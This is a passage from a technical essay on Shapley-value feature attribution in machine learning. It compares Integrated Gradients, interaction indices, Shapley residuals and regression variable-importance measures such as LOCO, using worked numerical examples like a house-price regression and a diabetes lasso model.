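Cancellation also occurred in a model trained on real data. In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied, and it was very accurate on the test data. At a light level of 320 and hour 10, the tree estimated the probability of occupancy at 0.01, against an average of 0.24. Adding the light level first raised the estimate by 0.16, but adding it after the hour lowered the estimate by 0.24. The light level's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes light look almost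 irrelevant to this prediction even though it matters a good deal in both cases.

### Features that change by degrees

In the cooperative games that Shapley studied, a player is in a coalition or out of it. A feature such as size can also take values between its baseline value and its input value, but the Shapley value with a baseline does not use them. With two features, it depends on the model's output only at the four corners of the rectangle between the baseline and the input.

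Sundararajan and Najmi compare this with Integrated Gradients, a method that moves from the baseline b to the input x in a straight line, changing all features together, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

They apply both methods to f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). The output is 0 at (0, 0), 125 at (5, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 216 at (5, 1). Depending on the order, the first feature adds 125 or 215 and the second adds 1 or 91. The baseline Shapley values are the averages, 170 and 46. For Integrated Gradients, the slope at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is 3(6α)² for both features, which averages to 36 along the path. Multiplying this by the distances the features move, 5 and 1, gives attributions of 180 and 36.

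Expanding the cube shows how the methods differ. The terms x₁³ and x₂³ equal 125 and 1, and both methods assign each term entirely to the feature it contains. The joint terms, 3x₁²x₂ and 3x₁x₂², equal 75 and 15. The Shapley value splits their total of 90 equally between the two features. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the 75, because x₁ is squared in that term, and one third of the 15.

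Integrated Gradients is a kind of Shapley value, based on a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Shapley developed for quantities that vary continuously. One can derive it by dividing each feature's move into small steps, treating every step as a player, and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. With two steps per feature, the scores for the cube become 175 and 41. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that, for any smooth function, the result approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps get smaller.

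Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. When features vary continuously, infinitely many other methods do too, and the uniqueness theorem no longer selects a single method. Sundararajan and Najmi restore uniqueness with further axioms. One, which both methods satisfy, is that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores. Adding the requirement that a feature's score never fall as its value rises, if the model's output never falls with that feature, singles out baseline Shapley. Integrated Gradients instead follows from requiring the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This is why Integrated Gradients gives scores in a ratio of exactly 5 to 1 for the cube.

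Sundararajan and Najmi find the split of 180 and 36 a bit more principled, which is reasonable for a function of a sum, since a unit of x₁ and a unit of x₂ are interchangeable. The choice is less clear for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. At (5, 1) the output is 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to the second feature, because that feature limits the output. Baseline Shapley attributes 0.5 to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both have changed.

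Integrated Gradients requires a differentiable model, which rules out tree ensembles. On images with a black baseline, it evaluates the model on dimmer versions of the picture, whereas baseline Shapley uses stranger inputs that mix original pixels with black ones. Neither method solves the problem in the earlier examples. From a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the product at (10, 0.1), and it gives 0 and 0 for exclusive-or written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The straight path takes the degrees into account, but the method still gives one score per feature, so any joint effect has to be assigned to individual features.

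### Giving interactions their own scores

One remedy is to score groups of features as well as single ones. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. In "not good", the word "not" should change the effect of "good". If the two words don't interact, the network needs fixing, but scores for single words can't reveal the problem.

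The four axioms no longer have a unique solution when they are extended to groups of features. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how various proposals each add a requirement to restore uniqueness. The oldest, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and derives the scores of pairs from them. The single-feature scores already account for the whole output, so adding the pair scores makes the total wrong. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the index gives 5 to x₁, 6 to x₂ and 6 to the pair, which sum to 17 instead of 11.

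Three later methods restore the correct total. All let the analyst choose the order of the explanation, which is the size of the largest group that gets a score.

- The Shapley–Taylor index gives every group below the maximum size its Harsanyi dividend, and spreads the dividends of larger groups over the groups of maximum size.
- Faith-Shap chooses the scores whose sums come closest to v(S) across all coalitions, using the same weights that yield the Shapley value when only single features get scores.
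- The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg start from the Shapley values and move interactions out of them, one group size at a time.

At order 2, all three methods describe x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ exactly, with scores of 2, 3 and 6. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if the features are independent and no interaction in the model involves more than n of them, the three methods agree at order n and recover the model's parts.

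They disagree when the model contains interactions among more features than the explanation allows. For example, the model x₁x₂x₃ outputs 6 at (1, 2, 3). If the features are independent and average zero, all of that output is a three-way effect.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 2 | – | – | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index, order 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 15 |
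| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1 | 3 | – | 6 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −1 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Shapley–Taylor correctly gives no feature an effect of its own, but it implies that any two features together are worth 2, when they are worth 0. Tsai and colleagues object that it assigns too much to the largest groups. Faith-Shap fits the coalitions better. It gives each pair a score of 3 and each feature a score of −1, which implies that two features together are worth 1. But the model doesn't contain these negative individual effects. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley agree in this example but can differ when more features interact.

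Only the dividends are exact for every model, but a model with ten features has 1,023 of them, compared with 55 scores in an explanation of order 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between accuracy and length. Computing their index exactly also takes exponential time, so in their experiments they first selected the features with the highest individual scores and computed interactions only among those. This is risky because the features in the exclusive-or example score zero and would be discarded before their interaction could be computed. For differentiable models, Integrated Hessians is a continuous counterpart, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the analogue of Shapley–Taylor built on second-order path integrals.

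Interactions among many features are also hard to measure with limited data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover interactions of known size from a checkerboard function, using up to a million samples to estimate each coalition's value. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but could detect a seven-way interaction without measuring it precisely. With too few samples, the estimates showed smaller interactions that did not exist.

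### What counts as an interaction

Statisticians were breaking functions into such parts before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a function as a constant, plus a part for each feature, plus a part for each pair, and so on. Many such decompositions exist, because one can always move something from a pair's part into a single feature's part. When the features are independent, functional ANOVA selects a unique decomposition by requiring each part to average to zero over any feature it involves. The parts are then the Harsanyi dividends of the conditional value function.

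The size of an interaction depends on the population, because the averages in this requirement are taken over it. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the joint part was 6 when both features averaged zero. If they both average 1 instead, the constant is 3, the single parts are 2 and 4, and the joint part is 2. The Shapley values change from 5 and 6 to 3 and 5, although the model and the input are the same.

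Bordt and von Luxburg show that this correspondence is general. They consider value functions that give the full coalition the model's output and give any other coalition a number that depends only on the values of the features in it. Each such function corresponds to exactly one way of breaking the model into parts, and vice versa. Choosing v therefore means deciding which effects count as separate and which as joint. The analyst can then defend a breakdown of the model, which is more concrete than a rule about imaginary coalitions, though the result doesn't establish which breakdown is right.

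Practitioners often plot a feature's Shapley values against its values across a dataset, and usually see a cloud of points around a curve. With the interventional value function, an additive model gives a curve with no vertical scatter. Scatter is a sign of interaction, because it means that people with the same value of this feature got different Shapley values because their other features differed.

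The scores are much easier to read without interactions, so one option is to train a model that has none. Bordt and von Luxburg compared a GAM with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The GAM did fairly well on all four, but on the more complex ones some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. More interaction didn't reliably improve accuracy, since the nearest-neighbour classifier had a lot of it and tended to predict worse than the GAM.

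### A warning attached to each score

*Shapley Residuals* proposes keeping the single scores and adding a measure of how much they leave out. For feature i, the method looks for a substitute game in which adding i to a coalition changes its value by the same amount as in the original game, and adding any other feature changes nothing. Such a game exists if i contributes the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, the method uses least squares to find the game that comes closest to meeting these conditions. The full coalition's value in the substitute game is i's Shapley value, and the remaining mismatch is i's residual.

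In an additive model, every residual is zero. In the exclusive-or example, each feature has a score of 0 but a residual of length 1, so the residual signals an interaction where the score is most misleading. Residuals can also be computed for groups of features. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residuals of x₁ and of the pair {x₂, x₃} are zero, but the individual residuals of x₂ and x₃ are not. An analyst can conclude that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

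The length of a residual shows that a feature interacts, but not what the interaction does. The admissions auditor would learn that the zero for gender can't be trusted but would still have to find the rule. Kumar and colleagues compute every coalition's value, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. They had not tested the method on users, and they caution that people may misread residuals as they misread Shapley values.

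### Rules without additivity

In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep one score per feature but give up efficiency and additivity, which they call linearity. They object that additivity makes too many games indistinguishable. For example, the Shapley values of exclusive-or are zero, so by additivity, adding any multiple of it to any other game on two features leaves both scores unchanged.

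Li and colleagues judge scores by the ranking they produce. An analyst adds the features one at a time, highest score first, and sums the values of v after each addition, so a ranking does well if the features that raise the output most come early. Li and colleagues give two four-player games for which the Shapley values produce the best possible ranking. When the two games are added together, the Shapley values produce the worst possible ranking. They found this example almost immediately by random search and say there are many more like it.

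Their own methods fit an additive approximation to v, a constant plus one number for each feature present, and use those numbers as scores. Ordinary least squares would produce an additive rule. They instead raise the errors to powers other than two, and a higher power puts more weight on the coalitions that the approximation fits worst. In tests on boosted trees for 12 datasets, a nonlinear method had the best average ranking on ten, compared with linear rules that included the Shapley value. Many of the margins were small, and no single method was best on every dataset.

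The nonlinear scores rank features better, but they no longer add up to the prediction, so they can't serve as a breakdown of it. Without additivity, an analyst also can't score a forest tree by tree. For datasets with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues had to approximate the nonlinear scores from a sample of coalitions, but could compute the linear ones exactly.

Their methods don't fix the two simplest failures either. They still give equal scores to features with identical marginal contributions, so both features get the same score for the product at (10, 0.1) and zero for exclusive-or at (1, 1).

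## Dividing the fit of a regression among correlated predictors

Like an interaction, correlation between features makes a feature's contribution depend on which others are present. This can happen even in a linear model. Statisticians met this problem decades before SHAP, when they tried to divide the R² of a regression among its predictors. Here each coalition S is a subset of the predictors, and its value v(S) is the R² of a regression on that subset. An analyst can fit every such regression directly, so there are no missing values to fill in.

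When predictors are correlated, the variance they explain in common is attributed to whichever enters the regression first. To address this, the 1980 method of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averages the increase in R² from adding each predictor over all orders of entry. In 1987 the statistician William Kruskal also recommended averaging over orders, but he averaged squared partial correlations, which measure how much of the still unexplained variance a predictor accounts for. Kruskal's averages don't generally add up to R², whereas those of the 1980 method always do. Lipovetsky and Conklin, who identified the 1980 method with the Shapley value in 2001, wanted a measure that stays stable when predictors are so strongly correlated that their estimated coefficients vary widely from sample to sample.

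### Eight regressions

The earlier example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, in which an unused feature received a Shapley share of 0.16, also works as a regression. Suppose the price of a house is Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is its floor area and X₂ is the quality of its neighbourhood. The number of rooms, X₃, has a correlation of 0.8 with floor area but adds no information about the price once the floor area is known. All three predictors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and neighbourhood quality is independent of the other two.

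The price has a variance of 2. Floor area alone accounts for 1 of that, so its R² is 1/2 = 0.50. The number of rooms accounts for a fraction 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in floor area, and therefore for 0.64 units of the variance in price, so its R² is 0.64/2 = 0.32.

| Predictors in the regression | R² |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Area | 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.50 |
| Rooms | 0.32 |
| Area and neighbourhood | 1 |
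| Area and rooms | 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood and rooms | 0.82 |
| All three | 1 |

Neighbourhood adds 0.50 whenever it enters the regression. Area adds 0.50 if it enters before rooms and only 0.18 if it enters afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so area's Shapley value is 0.34. Rooms adds 0.32 if it enters before area and nothing if it enters afterwards, so its Shapley value is 0.16. For any correlation ρ between area and rooms, the shares are 0.5(1 − ρ²/2) for area, 0.5 for neighbourhood and ρ²/4 for rooms.

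LOCO uses only the last two steps of the process, comparing the full regression with the regressions that lack one predictor.

| Measure | Area | Neighbourhood | Rooms | Sum | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R² alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.32 | How well does it predict by itself? |
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1 | How much does it add on average, if predictors enter in random order? |
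| LOCO | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.68 | How much accuracy is lost by dropping it and keeping the rest? |

An estate agent who records all three predictors and wants to stop counting rooms should use the LOCO value of 0, which correctly shows that the fit would not get worse. An agent who has no other data and is deciding whether to count rooms should use 0.32, the fit from rooms alone. The Shapley value of 0.16 is halfway between these two figures and is the wrong one for both decisions.

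LOCO can also mislead when features are correlated. A reader could conclude from floor area's value of 0.18 that size matters much less than neighbourhood, but dropping area and rooms together would reduce the fit by 0.50. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore suggest computing LOCO for groups of features. The analyst starts with one feature, adds others in order of their correlation with it, strongest first, and plots the total loss of fit. For floor area, the loss would rise from 0.18 to 0.50 once rooms was added.

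### Correlation distortion

Verdinelli and Wasserman use the term *correlation distortion* for the effect of the other features on a feature's score. They define LOCO as the increase in expected squared error when the analyst drops a feature. In a linear model it has two factors:

LOCOⱼ = βⱼ² × E[ (Xⱼ − νⱼ)² ], where νⱼ is the best prediction of Xⱼ from the other features.

They regard βⱼ², the squared coefficient, as the feature's intrinsic importance. The other factor is the variance of the part of the feature that the other features can't predict. For floor area, the product is 1 × 0.36, and dividing it by the price's variance of 2 gives the 0.18 in the table. They acknowledge that LOCO is technically correct here, but a reader could take a low value to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on the feature.

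The Shapley value doesn't remove this distortion, because it is a weighted average of LOCO values, one for each submodel that the feature could join. As an example, Verdinelli and Wasserman consider Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise, where every feature has variance 1, and ask how important X₁ is. The values below are in units of explained variance.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
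| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only X₁ has an effect (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | Only X₁ has an effect (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | X₁ has no effect (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | X₁ has no effect (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

Both measures are right when the features are independent. In Case 2, both make X₁ look unimportant if d is large, even though X₁ is the only feature in the equation. In Case 4, the Shapley value can be large even though X₁ is not in the equation.

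The preprint of their paper gives the last entry as γ²d², which can't be correct. The d − 1 other features are all the same variable, so together they account for a variance of γ²(d − 1)², and the shares can't add up to more than that. The first feature to enter gets all of it, and each feature has a 1/d chance of being first. With ten features and γ = 1, X₁ gets 8.1 out of 81. The objection still holds with this smaller number.

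Cases 2 and 4, however, are weaker evidence against the Shapley value than they look. If the features are identical, the data only show that Y equals some constant c times their common value, plus noise. The constant c is β in Case 2 and γ(d − 1) in Case 4, and the Shapley value is c²/d in both. No method could tell from data which copy belongs in the equation. Verdinelli and Wasserman would prefer to say that the importance of X₁ can't be estimated here, and they accept that the right answer is a matter of opinion. The house example is a better test. At a correlation of 0.8, enough data would show that rooms has a coefficient of zero, but its Shapley share is still 0.16.

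Their objection that most submodels are poor ones also applies differently to regression. These submodels exist, unlike a diagnosis from a patient with no blood pressure, but few people would use them. All of rooms' 0.16 comes from regressions without floor area, which an agent who has floor area on file has no reason to fit. This is also why they find a Shapley value of 7.2 hard to interpret. A LOCO of 7.2 means that squared error rises by 7.2 when the feature is removed, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 could be an average of many different gains, some from regressions nobody wants.

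### Axioms for regression, and what they cost

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose replacing Shapley's axioms with three of their own:

- *Functional dependence.* A feature's importance is zero if and only if the regression function, E[Y | X], doesn't depend on it.
- *Freedom from correlation.* Importance may depend on how the feature is distributed and on how the other features are distributed, but not on the relationship between them.
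- *Agreement with linear models.* If the regression function is linear, the importance of feature j is βⱼ².

The Shapley value of rooms violates functional dependence, and neither the Shapley value nor LOCO is free from correlation. Dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict makes it agree with linear models. For floor area this gives 0.36/0.36 = 1, the same as for neighbourhood, while rooms stays at 0. The paper recommends this normalized LOCO, which is free from correlation in linear models but not in general.

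In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024) developed a measure that meets all three axioms. It is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others and everything else stayed the same. To compute it, the analyst pairs the floor area of one house with the room count of another and uses the fitted regression to predict a price.

Some of those pairs will be houses with a huge floor area and one tiny room. The data contain few or no such houses, so the regression has to extrapolate, which a random forest may do very badly. In a simulation where one feature was nearly a fixed function of another, the decorrelated measure came out much too small for this reason. The measure is also more sensitive than LOCO to errors in the fitted regression. Its bias is proportional to those errors, while LOCO's depends on their square and so becomes negligible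 sooner as the errors shrink. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating probability densities and works worst when features are strongly correlated, which is when the measure is most needed.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "a Faustian bargain", and it is why they settled on the normalized LOCO. In their four simulated examples, it usually did better than the Shapley value. They judged each measure by how much it changed as the correlation rose, so their conclusion depends on accepting freedom from correlation as the goal.

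Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, doubt that correcting the lower scores of correlated features should always be the goal. In their house-price example, someone who wants to know what each feature uniquely contributes should discount area and number of rooms, because each largely repeats the other, and give more weight to neighbourhood. Someone interested in how useful each feature is for prediction may not want this discount, so the lower score is a distortion only for some purposes.

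They propose a "minimal axiom" instead, which is that a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature and the outcome are independent given all the other features. LOCO with squared error satisfies this axiom under the usual assumption that the noise is independent of the features, but the Shapley value does not. In their simulation, the outcome depended linearly on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6, yet the irrelevant feature still got a clearly positive Shapley value. Exact calculation gives it a share of 0.6²/2, or 18%, of the explained variance. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it covers only features that never improve the fit, whichever other features are already included. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one does improve the fit when no other features are included.

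### The case for averaging over submodels

LOCO can also mislead when predictors are redundant. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing and both predict mortality well, each has a LOCO close to zero, and a hospital that dropped both for that reason would lose a good predictor. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, make this a main argument for the Shapley value, which gives both tests the same positive score.

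They also interpret the score without reference to players. Let V(S) be the predictiveness of the best possible model that uses only the features in S, measured by a quantity such as R² or classification accuracy. In the formula for feature j's Shapley value, the weight on each subset of the other p − 1 features is the probability of drawing that subset by first choosing a size from 0 to p − 1, each equally likely, and then choosing that many features at random. The Shapley value is therefore the expected gain in predictiveness from adding feature j to the drawn subset. For rooms, the expected gain is 0.32 with no other features, 0.16 with one and 0 with both, and the average is 0.16.

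This is a reasonable interpretation of a share, and it fits some decisions. A researcher recommending measurements for future studies, for example, may not know what else those studies will record. But it would be odd for the researcher to believe that this particular lottery will decide it. If nearly every study of house prices records floor area, the expected gain in fit from also counting rooms is close to zero, and the researcher should use that figure instead of the share.

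Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the Shapley value gives collinear features positive scores but doubt that this solves the problem. Case 2 supports their doubt, since the score of β²/d shrinks as more copies are added, though they allow that β²/d is some improvement on zero. They think the method's real benefit is that it uses submodels at all. In the 2021 preprint of *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, they suggested in passing that submodels could be weighted by how well they predict. They later tried a version that gives most weight to submodels that predict accurately and whose features depend little on the feature of interest. In two simulated examples, it came closer to the decorrelated measure than plain LOCO did, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

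The amount of computation is a further difficulty. Williamson and Feng proved that for n observations it is enough to sample a number of subsets proportional to n, but with a large dataset the analyst may still have to fit thousands of models. They also derived confidence intervals that account for both the limited data and the sampling of subsets. When they applied the method to deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms led to similar importance estimates, as one would hope of a measure meant to describe the population rather than a particular model.

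*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), a measure of how much predictive power each feature gives a model. SAGE avoids refitting by averaging one fitted model's output over the features missing from S. It then measures how much smaller the loss is than if the model always predicted the mean. With squared error, the scores in the house example must therefore add up to 2, the variance of the price.

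How Shapley values divide the fit depends on the averaging. With conditional averaging and the best possible model, area, neighbourhood and rooms get 0.68, 1 and 0.32, which are twice their shares of R². With interventional averaging, the usual approximation, a model that uses only area and neighbourhood gives them 1 each and gives rooms 0. Whether rooms gets any credit therefore depends on the choice of v. *iSAGE* (2023), which adapts the method to data streams, acknowledges that the exact scores of importance measures are often unintuitive, even when the ranking is clear.

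### Dividing the variance of a computer model

Engineers face a similar problem in global sensitivity analysis, where they simulate a dam or a reactor and want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in the output. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value to divide the output's variance among the inputs, with v(S) as the variance of the output's conditional expectation given the inputs in S. The resulting scores are called Shapley effects. If the outcome is an exact function of the inputs, as the house price is here, each input's Shapley effect is its share of R² multiplied by the outcome's variance.

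Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, credit Shapley effects with making it possible to give correlated inputs meaningful shares of the variance. The usual method before that required independent inputs. Even Verdinelli and Wasserman say Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments, where the user controls how the inputs vary. A user who chooses the input distribution also chooses the correlations, and so is less likely to be misled by them.

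Herin and colleagues nevertheless looked for a different division and proposed proportional marginal effects, the rule that gave 0.50, 0.50 and 0 in the example. The rule starts from each input's LOCO value, the amount R² falls when that input is removed. When a total is shared between only two inputs, the rule divides it in proportion to their LOCO values. Area and rooms together account for 0.50 of the R², and their LOCO values are 0.18 and 0, so area gets the whole 0.50. Like the Shapley value, the rule distributes the whole R², but it gives nothing to an input that the others make redundant.

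For two correlated inputs of equal variance in a linear model, dividing the fit in proportion to LOCO is the same as dividing it in proportion to the squared coefficients, because the correlation reduces both LOCO values by the same factor. The division is therefore only as reliable as the coefficients. An engineer running a simulation knows the function, but in a regression on survey data with two predictors correlated at 0.95, the coefficients may be very imprecise. This problem led Lipovetsky and Conklin to the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues report that proportional marginal effects measured importance more accurately on real datasets with highly correlated features, but they also point out that such comparisons have no ground truth, which makes the claim hard to assess.

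It isn't obvious that rooms should get zero, either. In 2007, Ulrike Grömping compared the 1980 averaging method for linear regression with a proportional method by Barry Feldman that gives no share to a predictor whose coefficient is zero. She didn't accept this as a general requirement, because such a predictor can still affect the outcome through another predictor. If builders first decide on the number of rooms and the floor area follows from that, the number of rooms influences the price even though its coefficient is zero. A share of 0.16 is compatible with such an influence, but R² alone can't show that it exists, because the share would be the same if floor area determined the number of rooms.

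### A route to the same shares without submodels

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, separate two goals that people tend to mix in the argument over rooms. Someone choosing which features to collect should treat shared information as redundant, as LOCO does. Someone interpreting a model may instead want to know which measurements carry the predictive signal, and correlated measurements can all deserve credit for it. For example, genes that are active together may all reflect the same biological process, and giving each of them a score of zero would hide that process.

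Their method replaces the correlated features with independent ones, measures the importance of those, and passes it back to the original features. In the linear case with normally distributed features, this reproduces a division of R² that Genizi published in 1993. For area and rooms, the independent features Z₁ and Z₃ are the ones that satisfy

area = 0.894 Z₁ + 0.447 Z₃  and  rooms = 0.447 Z₁ + 0.894 Z₃

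The squares of 0.894 and 0.447 are 0.8 and 0.2. Area contributes a variance of 1 to the price, of which 0.8 comes from Z₁ and 0.2 from Z₃. The method then passes 80% of Z₁'s importance to area and 20% to rooms, and does the reverse for Z₃. Rooms gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and area gets 0.68. Dividing by the price's variance of 2 gives 0.16 for rooms and 0.34 for area, exactly their Shapley shares.

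The two methods agree whenever only two predictors are correlated with each other, but not in general. The agreement weakens the complaint that 0.16 is an artefact of regressions nobody would use, because the method without submodels also gives 0.16. That method comes from a paper by Du and colleagues, including Wasserman, although he and Verdinelli criticise the Shapley value because it can give an unused feature a positive score. The positions are compatible, because Du and colleagues warn that their scores describe how correlated features carry a signal and don't measure what a feature adds to the prediction.

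The analyst must also choose among many ways to turn correlated features into independent ones, and the data don't determine which to use. Genizi's is the one that treats area and rooms symmetrically. If the analyst instead kept area as it is and only the part of rooms that area can't predict, all of the importance would belong to area before the method passed any of it back. Du and colleagues therefore define their scores relative to a stated way of disentangling the features.

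### Choosing which predictors to keep

Many people who compute importance scores want to drop the lowest-scoring features. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe this as a "feature selection game" and cite applications such as choosing a vocabulary for language processing and selecting features for recognizing human actions. The Shapley value is poorly suited to selecting features, as a small change to the house example shows. Suppose neighbourhood matters half as much, so that the price is X₁ + 0.5X₂, and the agent can record only two of the three features.

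| | Area | Neighbourhood | Rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley share of R² | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| LOCO | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0 |

Area and rooms have the two highest Shapley values, and together they have an R² of 0.80. Area and neighbourhood would predict the price perfectly. Rooms ranks above neighbourhood because of what it adds when area is absent, which is irrelevant here because the agent will record area.

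Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) used counterexamples to argue, as Sarpong and Commey summarize it, that Shapley's axioms don't guarantee that the scores are suitable for choosing a subset of features, and that the game has to match the statistical purpose of the selection. Ma and Tourani (2020) conclude in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that selecting features by Shapley value doesn't in general lead to the smallest model with the best predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that keeping the top features in any ranking ignores sampling error and doesn't control how often useless features are selected.

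Ranking by LOCO can also mislead. If the correlation between area and rooms rises to 0.95, area's LOCO falls to 0.08 while neighbourhood's stays at 0.20. An agent who could record only one feature and chose by LOCO would pick neighbourhood, which has an R² of 0.20 on its own, over area, which has 0.80. Shapley values would lead to the right choice here, since area's is 0.44.

LOCO works better if the analyst drops one feature at a time and recomputes it after each removal. Rooms is dropped first, which doesn't lower R². Area's LOCO then rises to 0.80, because no remaining feature can substitute for it, and neighbourhood is dropped next. With other data, removing features one by one can miss the best subset of a given size. But an analyst who has computed exact Shapley values by refitting has already fitted every subset, and can look up which pair has the highest R².

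## A diabetes model and the features it ignores

In the house example, the number of rooms got its share of R² from regressions that left out floor area. A single prediction comes from one fitted model, with no smaller regressions, but a feature the model doesn't use can still get credit because of the rule for filling in missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a diabetes model simple enough that it is easy to see which features it uses.

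The data covered 442 patients with diabetes. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the outcome was a measure of disease progression a year later. The model was a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Only three features have nonzero coefficients: BMI (399), a serum measurement labelled s5 (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model accounted for 35% of the variance in progression. Age, sex and the other five serum measurements have no effect on its output.

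Sundararajan and Najmi then scored the features for 20 patients. The seven unused features had baseline Shapley values of zero, as features with a zero coefficient must in a linear model, but their conditional Shapley values were nonzero. Someone who took the conditional scores as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it uses a patient's sex.

### Where the credit comes from

A smaller example shows the mechanism. The model f(x, y) = y² doesn't use x. Almost everyone in the population has either (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is 2.5. Very rarely, someone has (5, 5), and the model outputs 25. We want to explain this prediction, which is 22.5 above the average.

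Everyone with x = 5 also has y = 5, so a person who knows only x can tell that the output will be 25.

| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v | Baseline v, with (1, 1) as the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| x | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| y | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| *Score of x* | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| *Score of y* | 11.25 | 22.5 | 24 |

Under the conditional rule, whichever feature joins first adds 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 11.25.

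This is consistent with the dummy axiom because adding x to the empty coalition raises its value from 2.5 to 25. So x is a dummy in the model f but not in the game v. With the interventional and baseline functions, a feature that has no effect on f has no effect on v either, so the axiom guarantees it a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that cooperative games have no counterpart to the distribution of the features, so Shapley's axioms were written for a single function. Explaining a model involves both f and v, and people usually care about f.

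Other expectations about f can fail in the same way. Suppose f = 100x + y, and the population consists of equal numbers of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output rises with y, but among people with x = 1, the conditional score of y falls from about 16.1 when y is 0 to about −7.9 when y is 1. This happens because everyone with y = 0 has x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the 100x term equals 100.

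Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of additivity, but this one depends on changing the list of players. If y² is scored with y as its only feature, y gets 22.5. In a second model that outputs x and is scored with x as its only feature, y gets 0. In the sum of the two models, y gets 13.25, not 22.5. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The failure still matters in practice, because an analyst who scores each tree in a forest on only the features it uses can't average the results to get the forest's conditional scores.

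### When no two patients are alike

Sundararajan and Najmi calculated the conditional averages directly from the data. To find v(S) for a patient, they averaged the model's outputs over only the people who matched the patient on every feature in S. This works badly for features with many possible values. Suppose a patient's prediction is 50 above the average and nobody else shares any of the patient's ten values. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the patient, so the first feature added to S contributes the whole 50 and the other nine contribute nothing. Each feature comes first in a tenth of the orders, so all ten score 5, regardless of whether or how the model uses them.

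In the diabetes data, many patients have the same value for features such as sex, so the features got different scores. But when Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise, all ten features got identical scores.

This is a different problem from the credit given to unused features. In the y² example, x would still get 11.25 with unlimited data, because x = 5 implies y = 5. The equal scores arise from estimating an average with a single patient, and better estimation can avoid them. One remedy is to count patients whose values are close as well as those who match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi tried margins of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which gave different scores, and they found it unclear how much smoothing to use.

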